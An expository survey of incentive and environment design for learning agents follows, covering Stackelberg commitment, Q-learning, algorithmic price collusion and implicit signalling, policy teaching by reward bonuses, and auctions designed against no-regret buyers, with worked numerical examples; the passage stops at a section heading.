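# Designing incentives and environments for self-interested learning agents that may signal to one another through their actions

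## The design problem: a principal, learners, and signals between them

Incentive design is the study of how one party can get the behaviour it wants from others it cannot command. Economists call that party the principal, or designer, and the others agents. The principal can set rules, pay the agents, give them information or restrict what they can do, and the agents then do whatever serves them best. Hyland (2026), in *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*, uses "incentive" for any stimulus, condition or event that moves an agent to act in a particular way, so money is only one kind of incentive.

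Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, traces the mathematical theory of this problem to two separate origins. The economist Leonid Hurwicz founded mechanism design in papers from 1960 to 1973, and V. N. Burkov started a parallel theory within Soviet control engineering in 1969. Neither school cited the other in its early years. In both theories, the principal picks the rules, the agents pick strategies, and the theorist judges the rules by the solution of the resulting game. Agents that learn from experience complicate the last step because they may never reach that solution.

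Sellers in an online marketplace set their own prices, and a platform that interferes with them may have to defend itself in court. Germany's Federal Court of Justice will hear a case on 26 January 2027 about the cartel office's order on Amazon's price controls, according to Schebitz (2026), in *BGH verhandelt über Preiskontrollen bei Amazon*. But the platform can still influence prices by deciding which offers buyers see first. *The Limits of Search Algorithms* (2025) analyzes a model with one buyer and two sellers, in which the platform commits to a ranking rule before the sellers set prices. The platform names a price for each seller and shows any seller that departs from it second. When it costs the buyer more to keep searching, being shown second hurts a seller more, so the platform can bring about a wider range of prices. Banerjee (2024), in *Price Competition Under Platform-Mediated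 Search*, adds filters and promotional badges to the display choices that shift sellers' prices. "Principal" means only the party that controls such choices, so the platform is the principal even if its goals differ from the buyers'.

### Two levels

Write $d$ for the design, $D$ for the set of designs that law, budget and technology leave open, and $b(d)$ for the behaviour that the agents learn under $d$. The principal solves

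$$\max_{d \in D}\; U\big(d, b(d)\big) - w\,C(d),$$

where $U$ is its objective, $C$ the cost of the design and $w$ the weight it puts on cost. That is the upper level. At the lower level each agent adjusts its own behaviour to raise its own reward, which depends on $d$ and usually on the other agents too. In the marketplace $d$ is the ranking rule and $b(d)$ is the sellers' pricing. The principal never chooses $b(d)$. It has to predict it, and most of the difficulty sits there.

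In *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026), the leader adds a side payment $x(i,s,a)\ge 0$ to agent $i$'s reward whenever that agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The agents do not affect one another, but the leader cares about what they do jointly. In *Position* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the leader has much more control. Its choice fixes the agents' possible actions, their rewards, what they observe and how the world moves from one state to the next. The paper's demonstration is an apple-picking game in which a principal taxes and redistributes the harvest every 50 time steps, while the players vote on whether the principal should pursue total output or equality.

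### Four levers

A principal can change payments, information, the available actions, or its own committed policy (a rule fixed in advance for how it will respond). Novikov gives a similar list for the Soviet school: incentive schemes, information, constraints and planning procedures.

The most obvious way to influence learners is to pay them, and a credible promise of payment sometimes works with little money changing hands, which is the idea behind k-implementation. Controlling what they learn can also be surprisingly effective. Garrido-Merchán (2026) computes a well-known example in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, a reference work that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward). A judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least one half, and 30% of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor who reveals everything gets convictions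 in 30% of cases. If the prosecutor instead commits to an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent, the conviction rate rises to 60%. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works but is still right to convict on a "guilty" report, because the probability of guilt is then exactly one half.

Removing an available action can help everybody. Garrido-Merchán describes a network in which adding a free link raises the travellers' equilibrium cost by a factor of 4/3, though the best achievable cost stays the same. In practice the levers overlap. A marketplace ranking, for example, is a committed response to prices that changes what buyers see and therefore what the seller earns.

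### Decisions, games and learning rules

In the simplest case, an agent with no rivals faces a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of every next state given the current state and action, a reward, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Garrido-Merchán's example is a slippery corridor of three cells with $\gamma = 0.9$. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. The value of the middle cell satisfies $V = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V$, so $V$ is about 0.976. The left-hand cell, one step further from the goal, has a value of about 0.857.

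Q-learning finds such values without knowing the probabilities. The learner keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run reward of each action in each state. After taking $a$ in $s$, receiving $r$ and landing in $s'$, it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just seen:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big].$$

The corridor learner's estimates start at zero, and its learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.5. The first successful step right from the middle cell raises the estimate for that step to 0.5. The next time the learner moves from the left cell to the middle, it earns nothing, but its estimate for that move rises to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$ because the best estimate at the middle cell is now 0.5. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it tries one at random.

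With several agents, each one's reward depends on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a higher reward whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both players would do better if both cooperated. For two sellers, cooperating means keeping the price high and defecting means undercutting. The marketplace's customers would like the principal to break up this cooperation.

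In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy first, and a follower observes it and responds. Suppose the leader chooses A or B and the follower chooses left or right. With A, the leader earns 2 if the follower goes left and 4 if the follower goes right. With B, it earns 1 and 3. The follower earns 1 for going left against A or right against B, and nothing otherwise. If both move at once, the leader plays A, which earns it more whatever the follower does, so the follower goes left and the leader earns 2. If the leader instead commits publicly to playing A with probability $p$ just under one half, the follower does better by going right, and the leader earns $4p + 3(1-p) = 3 + p$, or nearly 3.5.

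At exactly one half the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 3.5 or 1.5 depending on which action the follower picks. Theorists call the equilibrium a strong Stackelberg equilibrium if they assume the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and a weak one if they assume it breaks them against the leader. Wei and colleagues compute the strong version. The Soviet school also assumed favourable tie-breaking by default and called this the "benevolence hypothesis", but Novikov notes that arbitrarily small bonuses are enough to secure the same result in incentive problems. The bonus seems wiser for learners, because a learner with two equally good actions has no reason to pick the one the principal prefers.

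Regret is how much more a learner would have earned by always playing the single action that turned out best. Suppose a learner wins 1 when it matches an opponent's coin and loses 1 otherwise. If the opponent shows heads in seven of ten rounds, always playing heads would have earned 4. A learner that earned 2 therefore has a regret of 2, or 0.2 per round. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round goes to zero however the others play. Multiplicative weights, a rule that shifts probability towards actions with higher running totals, achieves this because its total regret over $T$ rounds grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. The guarantee is modest because the comparison holds the others' moves fixed, so it ignores what the learner could have gained by changing how they behave.

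### Why learners need not play the equilibrium

The classical shortcut replaces $b(d)$ with an equilibrium of the game that $d$ creates. Garrido-Merchán's worked examples show how this can fail.

Learners may cycle instead of settling at an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Two multiplicative-weights learners that start close to it drift away. After two thousand steps, one learner's probability of playing rock has fallen from 0.4 to 0.138, and a standard measure of the pair's distance from equilibrium has risen from 0.036 to 1.2. Their average play over time does converge, but this helps only a principal who cares about long-run averages rather than behavior at a particular time.

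Learners may also settle on a bad equilibrium even when their interests don't conflict. Suppose two agents share one payoff, which is 10 if both choose action 0, 6 if both choose action 1 and 4 if both choose action 2. The payoff is −20 if one chooses 0 and the other 1, and zero for any other mismatch. While its partner is still exploring at random, an agent finds that action 0 earns −3.33 on average, action 1 −4.67 and action 2 1.33. Both drift to action 2 and get 4, where a planner would have got 10. Environment design can easily fix this. If a principal insured the agents so that a clash between 0 and 1 gave −5 instead of −20, action 0 would average 1.67 and become the greedy choice from the start. Once both agents had settled on it, the insurance would pay out only when one of them explored.

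The third problem is exploitation. Press and Dyson showed in 2012 that, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed relation between its own long-run payoff and its opponent's, including an extortionate one. An opponent that keeps adjusting its strategy to raise its own reward then ends up at an outcome the extortioner chose.

No universal learning rule solves these problems. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no smooth, memoryless rule in which each agent knows only its own payoffs and sees the others' play can reach the Nash equilibrium in every game. The average play of no-regret learners does approach a weaker kind of equilibrium, the coarse correlated equilibria, which are joint patterns of play from which no agent would gain by switching to one fixed action. The set of these equilibria can be large. So $b(d)$ depends on the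 learning rule as well as on the design, and the principal needs to know how the agents learn as well as what game they are playing.

### Punishment and the folk theorem

Repetition changes which outcomes can be equilibria. Let two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma for ever, with discount factor $\gamma$, and let both follow grim trigger: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for good. Cooperating throughout is worth $3/(1-\gamma)$. Defecting now brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth $5 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Cooperation holds when

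$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \ge 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \iff 3 \ge 5 - 4\gamma \iff \gamma \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Defecting earns 5.67 against 5 for cooperating at $\gamma = 0.4$, but 6.5 against 7.5 at $\gamma = 0.6$. The principal can move the threshold between these cases by changing the payoffs. If it raises the lone defector's payoff from 5 to 6, say by showing the cheaper seller to more buyers, the players need a discount factor of at least 3/5 to keep cooperating. The threshold is also higher when the punishment is milder. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, sustains cooperation only from $\gamma = 2/3$ upwards, because below that a player does better by alternating between defection and cooperation.

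Grim trigger is one case of a general result, the folk theorem. If players are patient enough and can see what the others did, then (under mild conditions) almost any combination of payoffs that the game can produce is the outcome of some equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could hold it to. That minimum is 1 each in this prisoner's dilemma, so the theorem covers both the friendly outcome of 3 each and lopsided ones, such as 4.3 for one player and 1.01 for the other. We therefore learn very little from being told that the agents "reached an equilibrium" of a repeated game.

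The theorem establishes what patient players could sustain, but it doesn't predict what learners will find. It also depends on players remembering and observing each other's moves. Players whose strategies ignore the past cannot punish defection, so the only equilibrium between two of them is mutual defection. If players see each other's moves only through noise, they must sometimes punish an innocent partner, which reduces what they gain from cooperating. A principal who wants players to compete can therefore make their moves harder for each other to observe.

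### Messages, signals, and neither

Two sellers' prices may stay high together because the sellers talk, because they read each other's prices, or without any communication. A remedy for one of these cases can fail to address the others.

An explicit message travels through a channel meant for communication, such as an email or a chat between two software agents. Game theorists call it cheap talk when sending it does not in itself reduce the sender's payoff. If one agent knows which of two equally likely states holds and both earn 1 when the other guesses right, a single two-valued message doubles their expected payoff from 0.5 to 1. Messages can convey less when the agents' interests conflict. Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that, with the state anywhere between 0 and 1, a sender who wants the answer shifted by 0.05 can credibly distinguish at most three ranges, and one who wants it shifted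 by 0.25 can convey nothing, however many different messages are available. The principal can close the channel, record it, or set the agents' interests further apart. The law mostly targets explicit communication. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) recounts that courts have read the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, to require an express agreement with overt communication. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) likewise describes tacit collusion as legal under current theory.

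In implicit signalling, an agent has no separate channel and chooses an ordinary action partly for what another agent will infer from it. *Learning to Communicate Implicitly By Actions* (2018) studies cooperating agents that have no other way to exchange information. *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (2024) reserves a set of "scouting actions" as symbols for messages. These actions have no effect on the environment, or the same effect whichever one the agent picks. Those agents cooperated, but the technique doesn't require cooperation. A seller that matches a rival's price cut with its own and then gradually raises its price again is also telling the rival something, although it is hard to distinguish a signal from plain punishment in this case.

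Banning messages does not stop learners from signalling through their actions, and a marketplace can hardly ban prices. The principal has to change what actions reveal, who sees them and when, or how much learners gain by responding to them. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) uses the last approach. Its method measures how far a learner's behaviour after a rival's deviation differs from its behaviour otherwise, and subtracts a proportional penalty from the learner's reward. Ordinary equilibrium play of the one-shot game incurs no penalty.

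Coordination can also arise from the learning process itself, without any signal. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) analyses two Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma that explore independently. While both cooperate, each learner's estimate of the value of cooperating is high because its opponent cooperates too. When one learner tries defecting and the other soon follows, both find that defection now earns little and return to cooperating, since their estimates for cooperation are still high. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes the result as alternating phases of cooperation and defection, which arise at moderate rates of exploration. Signals are also unnecessary when two identical deterministic algorithms try the same prices at the same time, so that neither observes what undercutting would earn. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize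 Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds high prices when sellers optimise against a wrongly specified model.

A penalty on retaliation would have no effect on Q-learners that keep one estimate per action and no record of the rival's last move, because they do not retaliate. The designer has to change the learning rule or its feedback instead. These Q-learners stop cycling if they update the estimates of all their actions at the same rate. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites earlier work in which prices depended on whether the algorithm learns from counterfactual payoffs, meaning what it would have earned at prices it did not charge. A marketplace could supply some of that information.

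Researchers disagree about whether all of this should be called collusion. In a model by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, one seller can use any no-regret learner, and a second draws its prices from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the first seller. If the second seller does at least as well as it would by pricing randomly, prices stay within a constant factor of the monopoly price and both sellers profit, although neither threatens or signals to the other. Hartline (2026) replies in *Clarification of `Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* that only one of these sellers is competing, so the result shows non-competitive behaviour by one party rather than collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) treats collusion as a narrower category within high algorithmic prices. That division seems right for a principal, since buyers pay the high price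 whether or not it counts as collusion.

Hartline's point still matters for the remedy because it identifies whose behaviour has to change. One proposed audit measures a seller's swap regret, which is how much the seller would have gained by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged that price. This is a stricter measure than ordinary regret. In a two-seller market, the average price falls to the competitive level if both sellers' swap regret vanishes. In the example of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, the first seller can pass this audit while prices stay close to the monopoly level, so an auditor has to test the second seller as well.

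## Changing one agent's surroundings: policy teaching

With only one agent, there are no other agents to signal to, and the principal's main difficulty is that it doesn't know what the agent wants. It can't force the agent to answer questions about its preferences, and people often struggle to value things they have never had to compare. So the principal changes something in the agent's surroundings, watches what the agent does, and tries again. Zhang, Chen and Parkes gave this problem a general form in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (2009). One of their examples is a website whose owner wants users to contribute content.

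### The parts of the model

The environment $e$ is the current site. The agent's parameters $\theta$ describe its preferences and abilities, such as which parts of the site a user likes and how much time the user has. An agent function $f$ maps $\theta$ and $e$ to a set $f(\theta,e)$ of decisions that the agent finds equally good. The principal can make a change $\Delta$, such as moving or removing a module, from an admissible set (for instance, the site must keep to its template). A transition function $F$ gives the new environment, $e' = F(e,\Delta)$. A goal function $G(x,\Delta)$ assigns a value to the agent's decision $x$ and the change that produced it, so it can account for the expense or effort of the change.

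The principal knows all of this except $\theta$. Because it knows $f$, it can work out what any given kind of user would do on any version of the site. The function $f$ never changes. The agent chooses well in each new environment, but only the principal learns from one round to the next. The principal also sees what the agent does, so it avoids the problem of hidden actions that arises in contract design.

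If the principal does know $\theta$, it solves

$$\max_{\Delta\ \text{admissible}}\;\; \min_{x \in f(\theta,\,F(e,\Delta))} G(x,\Delta).$$

The principal starts from the decision it wants and looks for costs that would make that decision the best one. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the problem as inverse optimisation, since ordinary optimisation looks for the best decision given the costs. Because of the minimum, ties count against the principal, as in a weak Stackelberg equilibrium.

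Suppose a train journey costs a commuter 5 in money and time, and driving costs 3. Cutting the fare by 2 makes the two equal, so the commuter might still drive. A principal who wants the commuter to take the train has to cut the fare by slightly more, such as 2.01. When the agent minimises a linear cost under linear constraints, the principal can build in such a margin by requiring the target decision to stay optimal if any one cost moves slightly up or down. For a single target decision and a linear goal, the principal's problem is also a linear program, so it can be solved in polynomial time.

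### Finding out by changing things

When $\theta$ is unknown, the principal can use active indirect elicitation, which means inferring the agent's preferences from its responses to deliberate changes. The principal sets a target halfway up the range of goal values it might attain. It then picks a guess at $\theta$ that fits everything the agent has done so far, and makes a change that would reach the target if the guess were right. If the result reaches the target, the principal sets a higher one. If it doesn't, the guess was wrong, and the principal discards it along with any other values of $\theta$ that the new observation contradicts. When no remaining guess could reach the target, the principal lowers the top of the range to that target and sets a new target halfway up the smaller range.

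For example, suppose that a user writes a review only if the bonus for it exceeds 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 or 4.5, and the site doesn't know which. The site can offer a whole-number bonus of up to 5. A review is worth 8 to the site, so its goal value is 8 minus the bonus if the user writes one, and 0 otherwise. The site accepts any result within $\kappa = 1$ of the best possible value. The search range runs from 1 (the lowest value plus $\kappa$) to 8, so the first target is the midpoint, 4.5.

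Let the true cost be 2.5. The site guesses 0.5 and offers 1, and the user refuses. It guesses 1.5 and offers 2, and the user refuses again. It guesses 2.5 and offers 3, and the user writes the review, for a goal value of 5. To raise the goal value by 1, the site would have to get the review for 2 or less, which the user has already refused, so the search ends after three rounds.

If the set $I$ of candidate parameters is finite and goal values lie between $G_l$ and $G_u$, Zhang and colleagues prove that the principal needs at most

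$$\left\lceil \log_2 \left\lceil \frac{G_u - G_l}{\kappa} \right\rceil \right\rceil + |I|$$

rounds, because each round either moves the target or eliminates a candidate. In the example that is $3 + 5 = 8$. Doubling the range of goal values would add one round, but doubling the number of candidates would add five. The bound holds for any choice of guesses, and a good choice does much better. Had the site started by guessing 1.5 and offering 2, one refusal would have ruled out both 0.5 and 1.5.

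### Bonuses in a Markov decision process

The general model grew out of a narrower one. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008), the agent faces a Markov decision process and the principal adds a bonus $\Delta(s)$ to the reward in each state $s$. Zhang and Parkes call this policy teaching, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. Bonuses can't be negative, and their expected discounted total can't exceed a limit $D_{\max}$, whereas in k-implementation the principal can promise unlimited sums.

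A small bonus can change the whole policy. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the agent can stay where it is or move to the other. Each step gives a reward of 1 in A and 0.8 in B, and $\gamma = 0.9$. From A, staying forever is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, and moving to B and staying there is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 8 = 8.2$. So the agent stays in A, and leaves B if it starts there. With a bonus of 0.21 per step in B, moving there is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 10.1 = 10.09$, so the agent moves to B and stays. If the agent starts in A, the discounted total of the bonuses is 1.89. If the principal could give a total of only 1.8, it could at best make the agent indifferent between the two states. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (2024) also gives an example in which the principal's utility jumps as it reallocates its budget.

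An observer who sees the agent stay in A and leave B learns only that A's reward is at least as high as B's. The gap could be 0.01 or 100, and the bonus has to exceed it. In the companion paper *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) compare a bonus that is too small to a five-dollar discount on a car. If a bonus of 0.1 changes nothing, the gap is at least 0.1, so each attempt can narrow the range of possible gaps. Zhang and Parkes also point out that bonuses on states cannot induce some policies. For example, no such bonus can make the agent strictly prefer to stay in both A and B, so the principal would have to reward the action of staying instead.

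Rewards can take any value in a range, so instead of working through a finite list, the principal can guess the centre of mass of the reward functions that are still possible. If the agent doesn't respond as predicted, the new observation rules out at least $1/e$ (about 37%) of that set's volume. With two unknown rewards and 100 distinguishable levels of each, there are 10,000 combinations, but the principal needs at most about 20 rounds.

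If the principal wants the agent to follow a specific policy, a linear program finds the cheapest bonuses. If it wants whichever affordable policy serves it best, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Zhang and Parkes prove this with the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a limited capacity. Suppose the principal has a budget of 10, and the agent will run three errands for 6, 5 and 5, which are worth 9, 7 and 7 to the principal. The first errand gives the most value per unit of money, but paying for it leaves too little for either of the others. The principal does better to pay for the other two, which are worth 14 together.

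The simulations modeled a child walking home from school who would rather go to the park. With the best of four ways of choosing guesses, the parents needed fewer than seven rounds on average. Computing time was a tighter constraint than the number of rounds, rising from about 20 seconds for problems with 16 states to four to seven minutes for those with 20, on a desktop computer of the time. For the easier task of inducing one given policy, the companion paper reports around ten rounds in problems with up to 100 states.

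### Ruling actions out

A principal may only want to keep the agent from taking certain actions. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) study a designer who edits the agent's reward function so that every nearly optimal policy avoids the forbidden actions in the states the agent reaches. The designer can raise or lower rewards, and wants to stay close to the original reward function while the agent still performs well under that original function.

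This is computationally harder than prescribing a policy, although it sounds less demanding. With 20 states and two permitted actions in each, over a million policies are acceptable, and the designer has to find one that can be induced at low cost. Banihashem and colleagues prove that finding even an approximate answer is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cost within a factor of $\sqrt{(|S|\cdot|A|)^{1-p}}$ of the minimum, for any constant $p$ between 0 and 1, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 state-action pairs, that factor approaches 10 as $p$ approaches 0. The knapsack proof did not rule out good approximations, since knapsack itself has them.

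The difficulty disappears if actions don't affect which state comes next, because the designer can then treat each state separately. Suppose a forbidden action has a reward of 3, the only permitted action has a reward of 1, and the permitted action's reward must end up higher by 0.2. The smallest change, measured by the straight-line distance between the old and new rewards, lowers the first to 1.9 and raises the second to 2.1. For the general case, the paper gives a local search that chooses a permitted policy together with the rewards that induce it. The search worked in simulations, but the hardness result still applies.

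Other work has varied the agent rather than the goal. In *Multiagent Policy Teaching*, Dufton and Larson put several agents in one environment, where any change affects all of them. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) has a teacher adapt the rewards to the learner's current policy to speed up its learning.

In *Incentive Design for Adaptive Agents*, Kung (2011) studies an agent whose preferences change with experience, like someone who finds recycling less of a bother after a few weeks. The principal sees the agent's choices but not its beliefs. If the principal has a fresh budget every round, its best plan is to offer the whole amount for the target action and wait. If it has a single budget for all rounds, the best time to spend depends on beliefs it can't see. Kung proves that no method can then guarantee any fixed fraction of what a fully informed principal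 would achieve, unless the aim is to get the target action only once.

### An agent that looks ahead

The elicitation method assumes a myopic agent, one that responds to the current environment without considering how its response will affect the next one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is restrictive when the principal is learning, because the agent's decisions then affect the principal's later changes to the environment.

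In the review example, the site raises its offer by 1 after each refusal. Suppose the user's true cost is 0.5 and the site keeps paying whatever bonus its search ends on. A myopic user takes the first offer and earns 0.5 a round. A user who looks ahead can refuse 1, 2, 3 and 4 and then accept 5, as a user with a cost of 4.5 would. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking the first offer is worth $0.5/0.1 = 5$, and holding out is worth $0.9^4 \times 4.5/0.1 \approx 29.5$. Once the user who held out accepts, the site's goal value is 3 a round instead of 7. Even a fairly impatient user has a reason to pretend, since waiting for the second offer beats taking the first whenever the discount factor is above 1/3.

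The user can't refuse for ever, though, because after a refusal of 5 the site has no candidates left, so it gives up and withdraws the bonus. Zhang and colleagues use this threat to relax the assumption in a special case. The principal must care only about getting the target decision, whatever the change costs, and the agent must prefer any changed environment to the current one. A sufficiently patient agent then ends up making the target decision, because it wants the changes to continue. Zhang and Parkes add that the behaviour has to be attainable with the incentives available. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) analyses such strategic agents using game theory.

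These conditions guarantee the desired behaviour, but the principal may have to spend its full budget to get it. A user who holds out for 5 does write reviews, but at the highest price the site could offer. The result also doesn't cover a principal that cares how much it pays, like the site in the example. *Learning to Lead* (2025) considers a harder version of the problem, in which the agent can distort both its actions and what it reports about itself, and the principal doesn't know how patient the agent is.

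In the review example, the user loses little by pretending because their choices contain no randomness. One refusal permanently rules out a candidate, and once the user has accepted 5, they lose nothing by continuing to pretend. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) models a regulator that pays people to make sustainable choices and infers each person's profile from noisy behaviour. In this model, a person takes the train with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the train's advantage over the car, including the incentive, relative to the amount of noise.

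Suppose the noise scale is 1 and a traveller values train and car equally. The regulator pays such people 1 per train trip, and pays 2 to people who prefer the car by 2. An honest traveller takes the train 73% of the time and gains 0.73 per trip on average. If lying were enough to get the higher rate, the traveller would take the train 88% of the time and gain 1.76. But someone who really preferred the car would take the train only half the time at that rate, and a traveller who copies this gains just 1.00. Until the regulator is convinced, the traveller is paid the lower rate and can take the train only 27% of the time to keep up the pretence, which gains 0.27, less than the 0.73 from being honest.

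Araldo and colleagues derive an upper bound on what an agent can gain by imitating another profile, and the bound falls as profiles become harder to tell apart. A regulator can therefore benefit from being bad at telling profiles apart, even though it also targets its incentives less accurately. Simulations with data on Londoners' travel choices illustrate the deterrent effect. However, the model assumes that the agent commits to imitating one profile throughout, so the bound doesn't cover an agent that switches profiles partway through.

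## Selling to, and contracting with, an agent that minimises regret

A user who refuses small bonuses to get a bigger one later is looking ahead, whereas a no-regret learner considers only what its actions have earned so far. If the principal knows that the agent learns this way, it can plan a series of offers around the agent's reactions.

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) analyses a seller facing one buyer who minimises regret. The practical motivation was Nekipelov and colleagues' finding that most advertisers on Bing bid in a way consistent with no-regret learning. Search engines also rarely publish how they set their minimum prices, so advertisers can't work out the best bid in advance.

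### Learners that follow their running totals

The results depend on the learner being mean-based, as many standard learning rules are, including multiplicative weights. Let $\sigma_{i,t}$ be the total that option $i$ would have earned over the first $t$ rounds. A learner is $\gamma$-mean-based if, whenever $\sigma_{i,t} < \sigma_{j,t} - \gamma T$ for some option $j$, it picks $i$ with probability at most $\gamma$. It is mean-based if $\gamma$ shrinks to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows. With 1,200 rounds and $\gamma = 0.01$, the learner picks an option that is more than 12 behind the leader with probability at most 1%.

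An agent that minimises regret reacts slowly to change. If an option has given high rewards for 500 rounds, the agent can keep favouring it long after the rewards stop, and the principal profits from the delay.

### Free at first, expensive later

In an example from Braverman and colleagues, the seller has one item to sell in each round. The buyer's value for the item is 1/4 in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter and 1 in the remaining quarter, and only the buyer sees that value. A fixed price of 1/4 sells the item in every round, a price of 1/2 in half of them and a price of 1 in a quarter. All three prices bring in an average of 1/4 a round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds, and no fixed price does better.

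The seller can earn more by changing the price over time. It accepts only two bids, 0, which wins nothing and costs nothing, and 1, which always wins the item. The item is free for the first 600 rounds and costs 1 in each of the last 600. For each of its three possible values, the buyer keeps a running total of what each bid would have earned if the buyer had had that value in every round. The table shows the totals for bidding 1.

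| Buyer's value | After round 600 | After round 800 | After round 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 1/2 | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 150 | 0 | −300 |

The total for bidding 0 is always zero, so the buyer bids 1 as long as the total in the table is positive. With a value of 1, it bids 1 in every round. With a value of 1/2, it loses 1/2 in each expensive round, but the 300 it gained in the free rounds does not run out before the end. With a value of 1/4, it loses 3/4 in each expensive round, and the total reaches zero at round 800.

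From round 600 to round 800, the buyer pays 1 every time, for a total of 200. In the last 400 rounds it pays 1 only when its value is 1/2 or 1, which is half the time, for another 200. The seller earns 400, or $T/3$, while the best fixed price earns $T/4$. The buyer has no regret. With a value of 1/4 or 1/2, it ends up with zero, the same as if it had never bought.

The seller gains because the average price depends on the buyer's value. A buyer whose value was always 1/4 would pay 200 for 800 items, or 1/4 each. With a higher value it would pay 600 for 1,200 items, or 1/2 each. A buyer that understood the scheme would spoil it by acting as if its value were 1/4.

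Braverman and colleagues argue that a buyer that keeps paying 1 for something worth 1/2 can't tell whether the expensive rounds are the new norm or an anomaly. The mistake is obvious only to someone who knows the seller's plan. Still, the buyer would have done better to copy its own behaviour at a value of 1/4 and stop buying at round 800, when its total was still 200. Braverman and colleagues construct a better learning rule, which also has no regret about failing to copy its behaviour at lower values. Against a buyer that uses this rule, the seller's best strategy is essentially to charge the best fixed price in every round.

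### Taking the buyer's full value

With more than two bids on offer, the seller can take almost everything. Let $\bar v$ be the buyer's average value. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, Braverman and colleagues give an auction that earns at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\bar v\,T - o(T)$$

from any mean-based buyer, where $o(T)$ is a term that becomes negligible relative to $T$. In the example $\bar v$ is 1/2, so the seller gets nearly 600. Each bid is generous at first and expensive later. The seller times these periods so that the buyer takes the item in every round and still ends up with almost nothing, whatever its value. It can fix the whole schedule before the first round, without knowing how the buyer's values are distributed. No seller can do much better, because the buyer can always bid 0, so a no-regret buyer never makes a substantial loss.

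The scheme requires a buyer that is willing to bid more than its value. Such bids never help in an ordinary auction, so a sensible buyer might rule them out. The seller can still earn more from that buyer than it would with the fixed price, but the gain is smaller. Suppose the seller accepts bids of 1/2 from the first round and bids of 1/4 only after round 400, and a winner pays its bid. When the buyer's value is 1, it wins at 1/2 from the start, and by round 400 that bid has earned it 200 more than bidding 1/4. After that, bidding 1/4 would earn 3/4 a round instead of 1/2, but would need all 800 remaining rounds to make up the difference. The buyer therefore keeps paying 1/2 even though 1/4 would win. The seller earns 350 in total. For a single buyer that never overbids, the best design is a minimum bid that falls over time.

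*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the full-value result to any number of mean-based buyers whose values come independently from the same distribution. This is harder because the seller has to give the item to whoever values it most, so each buyer must bid differently for each value. The auction runs in long phases. In the first half of a phase, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so buyers do best by choosing the bid meant for their value, and they build up a surplus on it. In the second half, the seller adds surcharges that take the surplus back. Buyers then move to a new bid for each value, and the cycle repeats. Revenue comes arbitrarily close to the average of the highest value among the buyers.

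Cai and colleagues call this auction fairly impractical and don't intend it as a guide for real sellers. They also show that a falling minimum bid is no longer always optimal when there are several buyers, even if none of them overbids.

### Beyond the Stackelberg value

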